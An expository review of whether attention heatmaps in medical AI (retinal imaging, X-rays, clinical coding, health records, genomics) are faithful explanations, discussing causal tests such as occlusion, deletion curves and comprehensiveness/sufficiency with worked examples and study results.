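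Ciusdel, Serban and Passerini (2025), in *Universal medical image segmentation via in-context cross-attention*, did much more to justify the claim. Their model outlines an organ in a new image using a few example images with that organ already outlined. For each region of the new image, the model assigns attention weights to all regions of the examples, and the example outlines can affect the prediction only through those weights. The researchers also narrowed the window of pixels used to compute each example vector, because a wide one could bring in "unwanted long-range dependencies". They "conjecture" that the result is explainable by design.

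The model applies attention at three scales, with windows that span about 17% of the image size at the finest scale and 73% at the coarsest. A weight on one small region at the coarsest scale may therefore bring in information from most of the image. To support their conjecture, Ciusdel and colleagues compared their maps by eye with those of LayerCAM, a gradient-based method. They judged LayerCAM's highlighting of a part of the heart wall that the attention maps left dark to be an artefact. The model could also have depended on that area without the attention maps showing it, and a comparison by eye can't determine which explanation is right.

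Built-in attention can explain a prediction only if the vector at each position still represents that position, the map reflects both the vector and its weight, and no important information reaches the output by another route. RETAIN comes close to meeting these conditions if we accept its weights as given. A deep transformer is not guaranteed to meet even the first, because its layers keep mixing information between positions.

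Suppose a lesion lies in patch A of a scan, and an early layer copies the evidence into the vector for patch B, at the blank edge of the image. If the last layer gives B a weight of 0.9, the heatmap highlights the blank edge. The last layer does use that weight, but the heatmap wrongly assigns it to the original patch B, whose pixels contributed nothing. The prediction would change if A were covered, but not if B were. This is the best reply in principle to the built-in defence, and anyone making it accepts that the weights are a real part of the model.

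### Attention trained on expert masks

Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, found attention on a blank edge in a real model and removed most of it through training. Their network detects four signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages, and two kinds of pale spot, hard and soft exudates. It divides a photograph into a grid of 1,024 cells, passes them through four transformer layers, and pools them separately for each lesion type, so every type has its own attention map.

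The training photographs came with masks, in which experts had marked the pixels belonging to each lesion. Alghamdi and colleagues added a training penalty for attention that strays from the mask. For one lesion type in one image, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i m_i \ln\frac{m_i}{a_i}$$

where $m_i$ is cell $i$'s share of the mask and $a_i$ is its attention weight. If a mask covers two cells equally and each receives a quarter of the attention, the penalty is 0.69. If each receives half, it is zero. Training minimised the usual classification loss plus 0.3 times this penalty.

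The table compares models trained without and with the penalty on one of the two main test sets.

| Lesion | Share of attention inside the retina, without → with | Detection AUROC, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.58 |
| Haemorrhages | 0.79 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| Hard exudates | 0.84 → 0.99 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Soft exudates | 0.69 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.81 |

Without the penalty, nearly a third of the attention for soft exudates fell on the black border around the retina, where no lesion can be. Detection was almost as good anyway. Alghamdi and colleagues suggest that the transformer layers let every cell carry information from the whole image, so the model can pick up evidence of a lesion far from the lesion itself. (The border cells might also have short vectors, like BERT's separator token, in which case their weights would add little.)

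They interpret the result to mean that the classification loss handles the prediction and the penalty handles the explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the maps are the weights the model uses to reach its decisions, not a separate explanation. That statement is true, but it was equally true of the scattered maps. If two models of the same design can detect lesions about equally well, one with its attention on the lesions and the other with much of it on a black border, then a map's role in the calculation can't be what makes it a good explanation.

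However, the penalty may have improved more than the maps' appearance, since it also changes the layers that feed the attention. In a causal test, Alghamdi and colleagues gradually replaced the most-attended pixels with the retina's average colour. For haemorrhages in the test set above, the predicted probability fell by an average of 0.37 with the penalty and 0.21 without it over the course of the deletion. The drop was larger with the penalty for all four lesion types on both test sets, and the difference was significant in five of the eight comparisons. A reverse test, which restored pixels to a blurred image, gave more mixed results. Alghamdi and colleagues still describe the maps as "lesion-aligned evidence, not definitive causal explanations".

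If a model was trained on masks to make its attention follow expert outlines, its agreement with experts is no longer independent evidence that it found the disease on its own. The mixing objection also still applies, because a cell over a lesion can carry information from elsewhere in the photograph. If a trace of the camera helped the prediction, the model could still use it while its attention stayed on the lesion.

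### Attention as a source of hypotheses

Some biologists and computer scientists show attention maps without claiming to explain predictions. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, studied transformers that had learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and found attention heads that favour pairs of residues in contact in the folded protein. They called their analyses "purely associative" and, citing both sides of the 2019 exchange, declined to use them to explain predictions. They were interested in the protein itself, arguing that a language model automates something people can already do, whereas much about proteins is still unknown. Where a head departs from the recorded contacts, it may have learned a subtler kind of interaction that is worth investigating.

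*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that scores marking important regions of a genome can help scientists decide what to study first, even though they do not guarantee that a connection exists. *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026), which presents a model linking DNA, RNA and proteins, says that attention weights may not be causal but likewise "provide starting points for biological investigation". According to *Is Attention Interpretation?*, such investigation could reveal new disease mechanisms and new targets for diagnosis and treatment.

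This defence avoids most of the 2019 criticism, because a sound experiment doesn't depend on where the idea for it came from. But the leads must be better than those a researcher could get with less effort. Suppose that one in a hundred candidate gene pairs is a real regulatory link and a laboratory can test fifty pairs. Testing fifty random pairs would find an average of 0.5 real links. If one in ten of the pairs with the most attention is real, testing fifty of those would find about five. But if a plain list of genes that tend to be active together gives the same hit rate, the transformer has added nothing. This is a real concern, because *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that attention reflects such joint activity rather than a unique regulatory signal.

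A model with hundreds of heads will probably contain a few that match any given property by chance, so researchers also have to check for this. Vig and colleagues compared each head with the background frequency of the property, corrected for the number of heads, and with a version of the model whose attention weights they had shuffled. They selected the heads in their opening pictures because these agreed with known structure. That is a reasonable way to find useful heads, but the pictures can't show how often such heads give good leads. The most important leads are links between residues that the database doesn't link. The database can't settle whether such a link is a discovery or an error, so researchers have to test it by experiment.

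A model's accuracy supports a hypothesis drawn from its attention map only if the model used the relationship in question. Suppose a protein model predicts well and one of its attention heads links two residues. If the output doesn't depend on that head, the model would predict just as well whether or not the link were real, so its accuracy isn't evidence for the link. Without evidence of faithfulness, the only support for such hypotheses is the record of how earlier ones turned out.

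Studies that use attention this way report further reasons for caution. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) compared attention maps of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, with measurements of gene activity across the tissue. The maps captured coordinated programmes of gene activity, but the association might be causal or might come from features of tissue shape that both share. Maps with continuous bright areas did not necessarily make more biological sense, so a tidy map is a poor reason to pursue a lead. An older survey, *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019), repeats a warning that different attention architectures may lead to different scientific insights. In the current design of *Central Dogma Transformer*, attention between data types may be largely uniform across samples, and a map that hardly differs between healthy and diseased cells can't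 suggest what went wrong in the diseased ones.

### Attention as a pointer

Mullenbach and colleagues built CAML partly as an aid for people, and wrote that highlighting the relevant text is desirable "even if the codes are manually annotated". When people assign the codes, there is no prediction to explain, so the highlight only has to show the reader which sentence supports the code. In a discharge summary of some 1,500 words, that could save considerable time.

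One physician evaluated explanations for 100 predicted codes. For each code, four methods each selected a short passage from the clinical note, and the physician marked every passage that adequately explained the code.

| How the method chose the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
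| Logistic regression coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The description method looks for words that resemble the name of the code. It doesn't use CAML, so its passages can't faithfully explain CAML's predictions, yet the physician found them about as helpful as the ones attention selected. This is good evidence that a passage can be useful without being a faithful explanation, but weak evidence for using attention to select it. Attention does cover more cases, because word matching found nothing for about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set. Mullenbach and colleagues left those pairs out of the comparison.

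Alghamdi and colleagues suggest a similar use for their retinal maps. A map would show an ophthalmologist where to look first, which could shorten the search, and the ophthalmologist would still decide whether a lesion is real. They warn against using the maps to count or measure lesions, because each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. They also say a study still needs to compare accuracy and reading time with and without the maps.

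For a pointer to work, readers must be able to judge what they find at the highlighted spot, and they must not neglect the rest of the page or image. Alghamdi and colleagues' own data contain a hard case for the first condition. In one test set, nearly all the photographs without microaneurysms contain haemorrhages, many of them just as small, and the model gave these photographs almost the same microaneurysm score as the ones with microaneurysms (0.81 against 0.86 on average). Ophthalmologists can't reliably tell the two apart in a colour photograph either. A doctor who follows the map to a small red dot may therefore be unable to confirm or reject the finding. (The harm may be limited, since a survey of ophthalmologists concluded that grading the disease doesn't require the distinction.)

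Another weakness is that the softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a standard map has bright areas even when there is nothing to find, and rescaling the colours makes them brighter. The retinal network produces a microaneurysm map for every photograph, including those without any. Ciusdel and colleagues partly address this in their segmentation model by including a few artificial positions that can absorb attention when no example region is relevant. The weights on the real regions can then sum to less than 1, so the map can go dark.

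The best reply to the defence of attention maps as pointers is that people rarely use them only to decide where to look. Weng and Szolovits (2019), in *Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records*, describe attention as a way to highlight the "most consequential input" for a prediction, and say that interpretable evaluation is critical to convince medical professionals to adopt a technique. Both goals are reasonable, but they require more than a pointer. A map can misrepresent the model and still help a doctor find a lesion to examine, but it has to be faithful to the model if the doctor accepts a diagnosis because the map highlights a sensible place.

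## The case against, and the tests critics ask for

Some critics of attention heatmaps would accept a heatmap as an explanation once a causal test shows that the prediction depends on the highlighted parts. Others think that explaining individual predictions is the wrong safeguard in medicine, and that doctors should rely instead on evidence that the model performs well.

### Testing a map before trusting it

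Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ask for causal tests of medical vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. They argue that a heatmap highlighting the heart when the model reports an enlarged heart offers reassurance but not evidence. For a map to be faithful, they require that the model use the image and that its attention fall on regions that change the answer when hidden. The first condition is easy to overlook because a model that answers from the question alone still has attention weights over the X-ray, so it still produces a heatmap. One model in their audit gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

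A stable attention map isn't necessarily faithful either. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a detector of fake speech that attends over thirteen layers of a pretrained speech network. The attention map hardly changed when Won recomputed it on resampled data (a rank correlation of 0.99). Won then removed one layer at a time and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more (a correlation of 0.62). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only thirteen layers.

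In genomics, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretation methods, including attention. About 86% of the papers used a single method, nearly half checked the result by eye, and under 3% confirmed it with a laboratory experiment. Most reported one to three successes and no failures. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a drug trial that leaves out adverse events. They want researchers to check separately whether methods agree with each other, whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and whether it matches known biology. The checks need to be separate because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned the wrong biology will fail only the last one.

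### Occlusion, with four patches

Occlusion is the easiest causal test to picture. The tester covers one region of the image, runs the model again, records how far the score falls, and repeats for every region. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90. The image is divided into four patches, and a radiologist has drawn a box around patches 1 and 2.

| Patch | In the expert's box | Attention | Drop in score when covered |
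|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2 | yes | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | no | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Attention ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4 from most to least important. By drop in score, the order is 3, 4, 2, 1. The ranks of the four patches therefore differ by 3, 1, 2 and 2, and the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(9+1+4+4)}{4 \times 15} = -0.8$$

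The heatmap is plausible because 80% of the attention lies inside the radiologist's box, but it is unfaithful because the patches in the box account for only 0.07 of the 0.47 in total drops, about 15%.

A test on one image with four patches would prove little, because a random ordering of the patches has a 4 in 24 chance of giving a correlation of −0.8 or lower. Sadanandan and Behzadan divide each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, which takes 256 runs of the model per image, and average the results over hundreds of images.

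Occlusion can also miss evidence. If two patches show the same sign of disease and the model needs only one, covering either leaves the score unchanged, and both look unimportant. A sign much smaller than a patch is hard to locate. Covering a region that counted against the answer raises the score, so the tester has to decide whether to compare attention with the signed change or with its size. Attention weights can't be negative, which is a reason to report both comparisons.

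### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that remove or add many regions in sequence. Deletion starts with the whole image and removes pixels in order of their importance on the map, most important first. If the map is faithful, the model's score should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

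If we assume the drops in the four-patch example simply add up, deleting patches in order of attention takes the score from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.83, 0.53 and 0.43. The average height of this curve is 0.73. Deleting them in the order given by occlusion produces 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, with an average of 0.55. A random order would average about 0.67, so the heatmap's order does worse than a random one here. Without the random order, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.73 was good or bad.

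These curves depend only on the order of the patches. Weights of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 would produce the same curves as 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so passing the test doesn't show that a patch coloured twice as strongly matters twice as much. The two curves can also favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score better on deletion, whose first steps stay close to the real image, while maps that spread over secondary evidence score better on insertion, which starts far from any real image.

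Comparisons with other methods need care too, because Grad-CAM maps are specific to one diagnosis and rollout maps are not. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) averaged the gradient-based maps over all diagnoses to make the comparison fair, and much of the difference disappeared.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work with text usually ask about a selected passage rather than a full ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for this. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class given the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects. Then

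$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words. A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it hurts the prediction, and a *low* sufficiency score, because the selection alone nearly reproduces it. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and readers have to check.)

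The same calculation works for patches. Selecting the two with the most attention gives a comprehensiveness of 0.07 and a sufficiency of 0.40, while selecting patches 3 and 4 gives 0.40 and 0.07. In real models the two scores needn't mirror each other like this. If a note mentions diabetes five times, one mention may be sufficient even though deleting it changes nothing. The scores also depend on how many words the tester selects, and attention weights don't determine that number because every word gets some weight.

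A model's developer can inflate both scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether the input is a full text or an edited one and changes the model's output accordingly. On a task about the results of clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of randomly selected words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's accuracy on normal texts stayed the same. Few medical researchers would cheat like this, but the result shows that the scores measure how a model behaves on edited text, which may have little to do with how it processes an unedited note.

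### Overlap with expert marks

Applied papers most readily test a heatmap by its overlap with an expert's annotation. Some report the share of attention inside the expert's outline. Others use the "pointing game", which counts a hit if the brightest point of the map falls inside the outline. Both test plausibility, and they can mislead in either direction. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A faithful map would highlight the road and lose points for missing the car.

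Overlap also needs a control, since a large box in the middle of an image will contain much of the attention in any map that favours the middle. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore compare the true box with a shifted box, a box placed far away and boxes of random size, and they compare real maps with shuffled ones. In the four-patch example, moving the box to patches 2 and 3 would reduce its share of attention from 80% to 45%, and shuffling the weights would reduce it to 50% on average. The map passes both controls, even though the prediction hardly depends on the patches in the box. These controls can detect a map that is unrelated to the anatomy, but they don't test whether the patches in the box caused the prediction.

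Expert marks also do not always contain what a model needs. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that the words people mark as evidence do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A heatmap that matched the experts' marks exactly could therefore fail a faithfulness test.

### Incremental value over a simple baseline

To measure whether attention adds anything to cheaper information, researchers can predict the known answers twice on data held out from training, once from a simple baseline and once from the baseline and attention together:

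$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{attention}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

Suppose attention between pairs of genes identifies known regulatory links with an AUROC of 0.70, and a table of which genes tend to be active together achieves 0.72. If combining the two also gives 0.72, the attention weights have added nothing new.

Won ran a similar test on part of a speech detector that combines a pretrained network with handcrafted acoustic measurements. Switching off the measurements raised the error rate by 0.76 percentage points for replayed recordings but lowered it by 0.67 points for synthetic speech. A single overall error rate would have hidden that the measurements helped in one case and hurt in the other.

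An attention map can be faithful to the model even if it adds nothing beyond a baseline. The model may rely on joint gene activity, and its attention could reflect that accurately without giving a biologist new information. A weak baseline would also make almost any attention map look valuable.

### The trouble with hiding things

The main objection to these tests is that most of them feed the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. If a model trained on whole X-rays gives a lower score when a grey square covers the lung, the cause may be the hidden lung or the square itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. Petsiuk and colleagues had already noticed that revealing an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background could make a classifier label it a balloon.

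The choice of fill matters even for a model with no such quirks. For the linear score $s = 3x_1 + x_2$ and an image with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 1$, setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.3 for pixel 1 and by 1 for pixel 2, so pixel 2 seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 1.5 for pixel 1 and 0.5 for pixel 2, so pixel 1 seems more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that zero fill and noise fill favour different attribution methods for linear models. On image classifiers, they found that deletion rankings changed a lot with the fill. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and left a familiar-looking image.

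Poolpol and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a medical model, a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random order and for the two best methods. (Gradient attention rollout is rollout with gradients added.)

| How the test removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
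| Black fill | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White fill | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black fill, neither method does noticeably better than chance, probably because black patches disrupt the model wherever they fall. With attention masking, which stops the transformer from attending to a patch instead of painting over it, both do clearly better than chance. A critic who had used only black fill would have dismissed two maps that contain information about the model. Still, the same two methods ranked highest with all four fills, and the differences between them were small compared with the uncertainty. This evidence suggests that a crude fill is more likely to understate a method's merit than to overstate it, but it comes from only one moderately accurate model (57% correct over three classes).

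Attention masking resembles a remedy described in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). The paper notes that a vision transformer handles an image as a set of patches, so a tester can leave some out. Convolutional networks don't allow this because they need a complete grid of pixels. However, the transformer may never have been trained on incomplete images.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts the history of two more extensive remedies. A test called ROAR retrains the model on images without the highlighted parts, so that its training data includes such gaps. But this produces a different model, which may learn to use clues that the original did not use. The developers of a later test, ROAD, found that the shape of a gap can itself reveal the class. For example, a gap cut around the heart still shows how large the heart is. ROAD therefore fills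 the gaps with estimated values, which also avoids retraining. A generative model can instead paint in realistic tissue, but then somebody has to verify that model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address the problem during training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to reconstruct texts with hidden words, so hidden words are a normal part of its input. This is the neatest solution, but it doesn't help anyone test a model that a hospital already has.

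For existing models, the most practical safeguard is a set of comparisons. As a control, the video study removes an equal number of randomly chosen parts, which shows how much damage removal causes in general. Sadanandan and Behzadan use a grey fill in their main test and then try other fills, none of which reversed their negative finding. They also run two ordinary X-ray classifiers through the overlap and insertion tests as positive controls, to show that a map can pass. They report no such control for the correlation with occlusion, where it would have been useful because nobody knows how high that correlation should be for a good map.

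A failed test is reasonable evidence against a map if the test uses controls like these. Otherwise, the failure may only show that the model performs poorly on images with grey squares. Doubts about a test still don't justify trusting an untested map.

### Validation instead of explanation

A map that passes all these tests still shows only where the evidence was, and the diagnosis may be wrong. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised explanations of single cases in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise their argument and reply to it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). According to this summary, explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but they are a poor guide to an individual patient, because a doctor often can't judge whether the explanation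 for that patient makes sense and has to fall back on intuition. If the map highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises a kidney and assumes the model did too.

Ghassemi still supported some forms of transparency. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave in 2020, she wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. She also wanted developers and auditors to use explanations to look for bias.

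The alternative is to validate the model by comparing its predictions with the truth in patients whose data were not used to develop it, preferably at other hospitals and in separate groups of patients, and to keep checking after it enters use. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) calls rigorous validation "the only acceptable way" to assess a model's performance and biases. It compares models to drugs, which doctors prescribe on the basis of staged trials even when nobody knows how they work. On this view, how often the model is right about similar people matters to the patient, and a heatmap is at best a distraction from that.

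Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One objection they quote is that a drug's effect carries over to new places better than a model's accuracy does. For example, a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development could not grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand, because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this limitation is a fact about the model and its data, which good documentation and testing can reveal. They seem right about this case, because a heatmap would not have fixed the lighting. They add that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

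Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy", because a hospital can demand both. They also think the problem with explaining single cases mostly concerns images, where one pixel means nothing by itself. In a health record, a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on body mass index and glucose can judge whether that is reasonable. Since trials are slow and expensive, explanations could also help developers discard an implausible model before a trial.

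Both suggestions depend on the explanation being faithful. If the highlighted glucose value had no effect on the prediction, the doctor would be judging a reason the model never used. Screening models by their attention maps could also discard good ones, such as the retinal network that placed some of its attention on the black border.

Even if validation shows that a model is right for 950 of 1,000 test patients, a doctor still doesn't know whether it will be right for the next one. A heatmap could help if maps for wrong predictions looked different from maps for right ones, and if the difference added information beyond the model's own confidence score. Researchers can test this without settling what counts as an explanation.

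Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, respond to a different criticism, that explanations are worthless if they only approximate how a model works. They note that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they actually reached a judgement, and we still rely on them. An approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change if the input did. This is a good defence of approximation, but an attention map can fail to provide that help. A doctor who relied on the four-patch heatmap would expect covering patch 1 to change the score most, but it would lower the score by only 0.02.

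## Clinical text and health records: do the weights track the prediction?

In 2019, Jain, Wallace and Mohammadi repeated the tests from *Attention is not Explanation* on hospital notes, and in 2020 a Korean team tested attention on health survey data. Both studies advised against reading the weights as explanations. More recent tests on medical coding, where a model assigns diagnosis codes to a hospital stay, have been more favorable to attention, though they also found new faults in it.

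### Two early warnings

Jain and colleagues used MIMIC-III, an American intensive-care database, to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days, whether the patient would die within a year, and which of 25 conditions the patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 people who had hip or knee operations at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications, treating hips and knees as separate tasks. The notes averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient.

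The first check was whether attention improved the predictions. The table gives the AUROC of an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with different kinds of attention, and of logistic regression on the words in the notes.

| Task | LSTM, no attention | LSTM, learned attention | Learned attention replaced after training | LSTM trained with the replacement | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
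| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUROC by 8 to 13 points, but only to about the level of logistic regression. A hospital that wanted readable reasons for these five predictions could have used logistic regression with almost no loss in AUROC.

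The weights did poorly as explanations. Jain and colleagues measured the agreement between attention and gradients with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares words in pairs. For the LSTM, the average correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. A value of 0.24 means that the two rankings agree on which word matters more in about 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant in every document, but with thousands of words per document, even a weak correlation will be significant. A simpler encoder that handles each word separately had correlations between 0.55 and 0.89, much as in the general study.

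Jain and colleagues also repeated the general study's tests, in which the attention weights are shuffled or substituted. With every encoder they tried, the prediction barely changed in most cases. For one intensive-care note, it went from 0.694 to 0.699.

The replacement weights in the table come from a test that the general study did not include. Jain and colleagues took the absolute value of the coefficient that logistic regression gives each word, put these values through a softmax, and used the results as attention weights. In one version they swapped these weights into a finished LSTM, and in the other they trained the LSTM with them from the start. Accuracy usually stayed close to the original, although the new weights could differ considerably from the learned ones.

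The second version partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-edited weights, because the rest of the network learned with the replacement in place. But it shows only that an LSTM can do without learned attention; the original LSTM may still have depended on its own weights. The replacement also gives more weight to words that predict the outcome, so its success doesn't mean that any weights would work. Swapping the weights after training lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for the 25 conditions from 0.58 to 0.48. This measure is stricter when most patients don't have the condition. Jain and colleagues concluded that treating the weights as explanations was "unwarranted", which seems right for the LSTM but less clear for the simpler encoder.

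Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, used tabular data instead of text. They trained models to identify who had diabetes, using eight years of a Korean national health survey with 33,065 people and 127 input variables. They deliberately left fasting blood sugar among the inputs. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes, so a sound measure of importance should rank it near the top.

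They compared four designs, with either one attention layer or twenty, and either fixed attention weights or weights drawn from a learned normal distribution (to allow for uncertainty). All four predicted well, with AUROCs from 0.948 to 0.976, though a network without attention reached 0.977. Blood sugar was not among the six highest-weighted variables in any of them. How much a person walked was in all four lists, and flu vaccination, home ownership and receipt of a living allowance also appeared. Standard statistics put age, blood sugar and a related blood test first.

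Kim and colleagues trained each design ten times on overlapping parts of the data. With fixed weights, the average correlation between the attention values of two runs was 0.1 or less. In a typical run of the single-layer design, attention was as concentrated as if about four variables shared all of it. Averaged over the ten runs, however, no variable had more than 0.06, so the weight evidently fell on different variables in different runs.

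The designs with uncertainty looked far more consistent, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.66, but this is less impressive because their training includes a term that keeps the weights small and even. Kim and colleagues measured concentration by the sum of the squared weights, which would be 0.008 if all 127 variables had equal weight. These designs scored 0.01, so their maps were nearly flat, apart from a few variables such as walking.

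This is good evidence that attention is a poor way to find risk factors for diabetes. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Kim and colleagues compared the weights with how strongly each variable is associated with diabetes in the data, and a model may rely on a variable more or less than that association suggests. They ran no causal test. A simple one would be to shuffle the blood sugar values, along with the related blood test that could stand in for them, among the people in the test set and measure the drop in AUROC. They also scaled ordinary survey answers to between 0 and 1 but entered missing ones as 99,999, which may have distorted the weights and which they acknowledged was not a robust approach.

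### Evidence marked by professional coders

Researchers have tested attention more thoroughly on medical coding than on any other clinical task. A model such as CAML uses attention to highlight words in the patient's record for each code it assigns. For years nobody could measure how good the highlighting was, because hospital databases list a patient's codes without marking the passages that justify them.

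*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first open dataset of text evidence for medical billing codes. Professional coders recoded 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III and marked the text supporting each code. For hospital billing, they marked *sufficient* evidence, meaning enough to justify the code, and found 3,934 passages. On 52 of the stays, a second team coded for physicians' fees and marked *complete* evidence, meaning every supporting passage, and found 5,563. The passages average about two tokens.

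Even professional coders don't mark the same words when they work independently. When two of them marked the same three charts, their agreement was 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as strong. After discussion, it rose to at least 0.96. The coders often disagreed because they had marked the same fact in different places. If a note mentions hypertension four times and the coder marks the first mention, a heatmap that highlights the third will lose points even though it would satisfy a reader. Scores against these marks therefore understate how plausible a heatmap is.

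### How attention compares with other methods

Most earlier coding studies used attention without comparing it with anything else. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) compared it with alternatives in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, using 61 discharge summaries from MDACE. Their model processes each summary with a transformer, followed by a final attention layer with a separate list of weights for each code. They trained the model ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

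They measured plausibility as the overlap (F1) between the highlighted tokens and the coders' marks. They measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over selections of up to 100 tokens and expressed as a share of the model's original probability for the code.

| Method | Plausibility: F1 with coders' marks (%) | Faithfulness: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Faithfulness: sufficiency (lower is better) |
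|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The attribution methods DeepLIFT, input × gradient and integrated gradients work backwards from the output to the input. Edin and colleagues propose AttInGrad, which multiplies each token's attention weight by its input × gradient score, so a token needs high values of both to stand out.

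Attention does well here by the standards of the 2019 studies. Hiding the tokens it ranks highest lowers the model's predicted probability by 82% on average, slightly more than for the gradient methods. Attention does worse on sufficiency. When only the top-ranked tokens remain, the probability falls by 29%, compared with 17% to 19% for the gradient methods, so attention misses some words that matter. Which method is more faithful depends on which of the two scores is given more weight. Attention also matches the coders' marks better than the gradient methods do, but that result concerns plausibility and should not be used to decide which method is more faithful.

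The tests replace words with a mask token, which is probably less disruptive than putting a grey square on an X-ray, because the transformer was trained to fill in masked words before it was trained on clinical coding. The sufficiency test disrupts the input more, since it leaves at most 100 tokens of a long document visible.

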